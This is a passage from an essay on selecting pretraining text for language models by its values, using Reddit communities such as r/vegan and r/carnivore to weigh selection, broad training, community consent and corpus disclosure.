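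r/vegan's members think that they are in the abolitionists' position, and most people disagree. A value label can't settle who is right. It may even lead a developer to choose the wrong text for the value he or she wants. r/vegan's posts were slightly more relevant to universalism, which includes protecting nature, than those of r/carnivore, but r/carnivore had the more positive stance towards it. Vegans may simply write more about cruelty to animals, which the classifier could count as universalism being violated. If so, a developer who selected for a positive stance would prefer the meat-eaters' forum because its members complain less about the treatment of animals.

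The labels look even less suitable for choosing between communities at the extremes, because nobody would knowingly choose the forums ranked there to make an assistant more conformist or less so. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), a thesis that includes the Reddit study, lists the ten subreddits most favourable to conformity. Five are about cryptocurrencies, including r/nanotrade and r/Vechain, and another is r/steroids. The ten most hostile include the rap forums and forums about anime wallpapers and the video game Cookie Run.

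Gabriel thinks that finding the true moral theory would not settle who decides, because reasonable people would still disagree, and building one group's theory into a powerful technology could let that group dominate the others. He instead looks for fair ways to choose principles, and discusses three.

Gabriel's first approach is to use principles that people already accept for their own different reasons. His main example is human rights, which would give a developer grounds to remove a call for genocide. But human rights give no guidance on how much of a corpus should favour conformity, because people with very different values, such as a vegan and a cattle farmer, can both respect them. Published principles for AI don't help much either. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of them that found agreement on words such as "fairness" but not on their meaning. Companies had written the largest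 share, and Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented in the debate.

The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. This seems to favour keeping minority views in a corpus, because someone who might turn out to be either a vegan or a cattle farmer would probably not risk a model that could understand only one of them.

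The third is to combine people's own preferences, for example by voting. But majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three voters rank the values they want a model to favour:

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tradition | Security | Self-direction |
| B | Security | Self-direction | Tradition |
| C | Self-direction | Tradition | Security |

Two of the three prefer tradition to security, two prefer security to self-direction, and two prefer self-direction to tradition. Whichever value is chosen, a majority would prefer another. Gabriel notes that this difficulty is general. Mathematicians and economists have proved that every rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one breaks at least one condition that most people would consider mild. Real votes still produce decisions that people accept, but the result depends partly on the voting rule, so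 someone has to choose the rule too.

Another objection is that selection may remove knowledge along with bad views. Models pretrained without toxic text were worse at recognising it, and a model trained without any serious argument for veganism would presumably be bad at answering one. A defender of selection can reply that the developer should change which views the model favours by default while still letting it learn the others, for example by tagging text instead of deleting it. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it accepts that the corpus itself should be broad.

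### Training broadly and settling values later

On this view, a corpus should be informative, but its contents need not be admirable. Developers would keep r/vegan, r/carnivore and forums whose members despise both, then decide in post-training how the assistant should behave. People could directly discuss that decision, such as whether an assistant should bring up animal suffering when a user asks for a beef recipe. Developers could also revise their decision without repeating the most expensive stage of training. A vegan who asked for a vegan's perspective would get one based on what vegans wrote.

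Gabriel calls a more general form of this idea the "simple thesis": that engineers can first solve the technical problem and then load whatever values we like. He doubts it because the way engineers build a system may limit which values it can hold. For example, reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a reward, which fits moral theories about producing the most good more easily than theories on which people have rights that no amount of good can outweigh. A corpus may impose limits too. Experiments have found that some effects of pretraining last through post-training, and that reward models inherit preferences from the language models they are built from.

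Post-training can also narrow the range of views that a model learns from a varied corpus. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current methods of training models to follow instructions made them worse at adopting different people's judgements and at matching the distribution of a population's answers. Before that training, the models were hard to use because they followed instructions poorly. Keeping r/vegan in the corpus might therefore achieve little if later training taught the assistant to give everyone the same answer about meat.

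This damage may be avoidable. Sorensen combined more than 40 datasets in which a model must infer from examples whose judgements to reproduce, or what range of answers to give. Training on them improved both instruction-following and several kinds of pluralism. Gabriel also thinks openness to many values is a good design goal, provided that developers work towards it deliberately and don't assume it will happen by itself.

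Broad pretraining looks like a sensible default, but it leaves the question of whose values the assistant should have to post-training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls that question important and unaddressed, and warns against aligning models to a "Silicon Valley default". The raters and managers who decide an assistant's values at that stage are far fewer than the people who wrote its corpus, and probably less varied.

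### Letting communities decide

Under the positions so far, developers may use community text if they use it well. But people in a forum write for one another, and few who posted on r/vegan ten years ago can have expected their posts to train a commercial product. Talat and colleagues mention a university's guidance that asking for a person's opinion could count as research on human subjects, which normally needs ethical review. Collecting old posts isn't the same as asking for opinions, but a developer who collects them to capture the writers' values has much the same aim as a researcher with a questionnaire, who would have to get consent.

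The reasons are stronger in support groups and other safe spaces, where members could be harmed. In their ethics statement, Borenstein and colleagues ask researchers to respect these spaces and handle the data with care, but they don't mention asking members for permission.

It isn't obvious who could consent on behalf of an online community. A licence from Reddit gives the site's permission but not the writers'. A forum's moderators know its members better, but nobody chose them for this purpose. A vote would require deciding who counts as a member, since many people comment only once and an active minority writes most of the text. If 60% of a forum voted to take part, a developer could leave out the posts of the other 40%, but the remaining replies would often quote or describe the excluded posts. Members might also change their minds after training, when deleting their posts from the corpus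 would no longer remove what the model had learned from them.

Refusing also has a drawback for the community. If r/vegan withdrew, a model would still learn about vegans from newspaper columns, jokes and r/carnivore. The communities most eager to take part might be those with something to sell or a cause to promote, so a corpus built on consent could be less representative than one built without it. r/vegan would probably stay in, because its members want to persuade people.

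Some groups, though, are better off left out of the training data. The same thesis lists r/exmuslim, a forum for people who have left Islam, among the ten subreddits most hostile to tradition. Leaving Islam is a crime in some countries, and a model that had learned how members write and what they confide could help a relative or an official identify one of them. Better representation would do little to make up for that danger. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that steering a model towards a broadly defined group can reduce its members to a stereotype, so the group might take the risk and still be misrepresented.

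A reasonable rule for including forums would depend on how much risk their members face. Developers could include public forums that argue for a cause by default and let them opt out, but include support groups and forums for people at risk only if they ask to join. They couldn't rely on value labels to separate the two groups, because a classifier that detects rejection of social norms can give r/vegan and r/exmuslim similar scores. Publishing the labels could even do harm, since a public ranking of forums by hostility to tradition would help persecutors find targets.

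### Publishing what is in the corpus

Ceron and colleagues, who measured the leftward lean of several corpora, oppose correcting it by balancing the two sides. They consider real political neutrality impossible, because giving every opinion an equal opportunity could mean making room for defences of Nazism, which might violate constitutions or human rights. They argue that developers should instead document what a corpus contains, clearly enough for others to trace a model's behaviour back to its data and audit it. They add that policymakers could require developers to explain particular choices in selecting the text.

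Disclosing a corpus's sources and filtering has the practical advantage that people can agree on it even when they disagree about values. A vegan, a cattle farmer and a government can all want to know how much of a corpus came from r/vegan and why a filter removed the rest. Disclosure also addresses part of Talat and colleagues' complaint about Delphi, because people need to see which norms a model was trained on before they can contest them.

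But publishing documentation of a corpus does not change the corpus. Few users could do much with the knowledge that a model's training text leaned left or favoured security, especially if every large corpus leaned the same way. The figures would also be hard to interpret, because the known links between a corpus's composition and a model's answers are mostly correlations. Ceron and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions could shift a model's politics for propaganda, and detailed documentation might show them where to start.

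Defenders of disclosure can reply that the other positions are unworkable without it, because nobody could tell whether a corpus is representative, whether a developer has selected for certain values, or whether a community that opted out is actually absent. This is persuasive, but disclosure alone would not settle whose values a corpus should carry.

What developers disclose also matters. A table that listed r/vegan as "hostile to conformity" would mislead readers about the forum, even though it reported the classifier's output accurately. Readers would learn much more from the forum's share of the tokens, the rules that removed some of its posts, and a sample of the removed posts. Even naming r/exmuslim on a public list might draw unwanted attention to its members. For forums of that kind, a developer could publish only a combined total and show the full list to an independent auditor who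 had agreed to keep it confidential.
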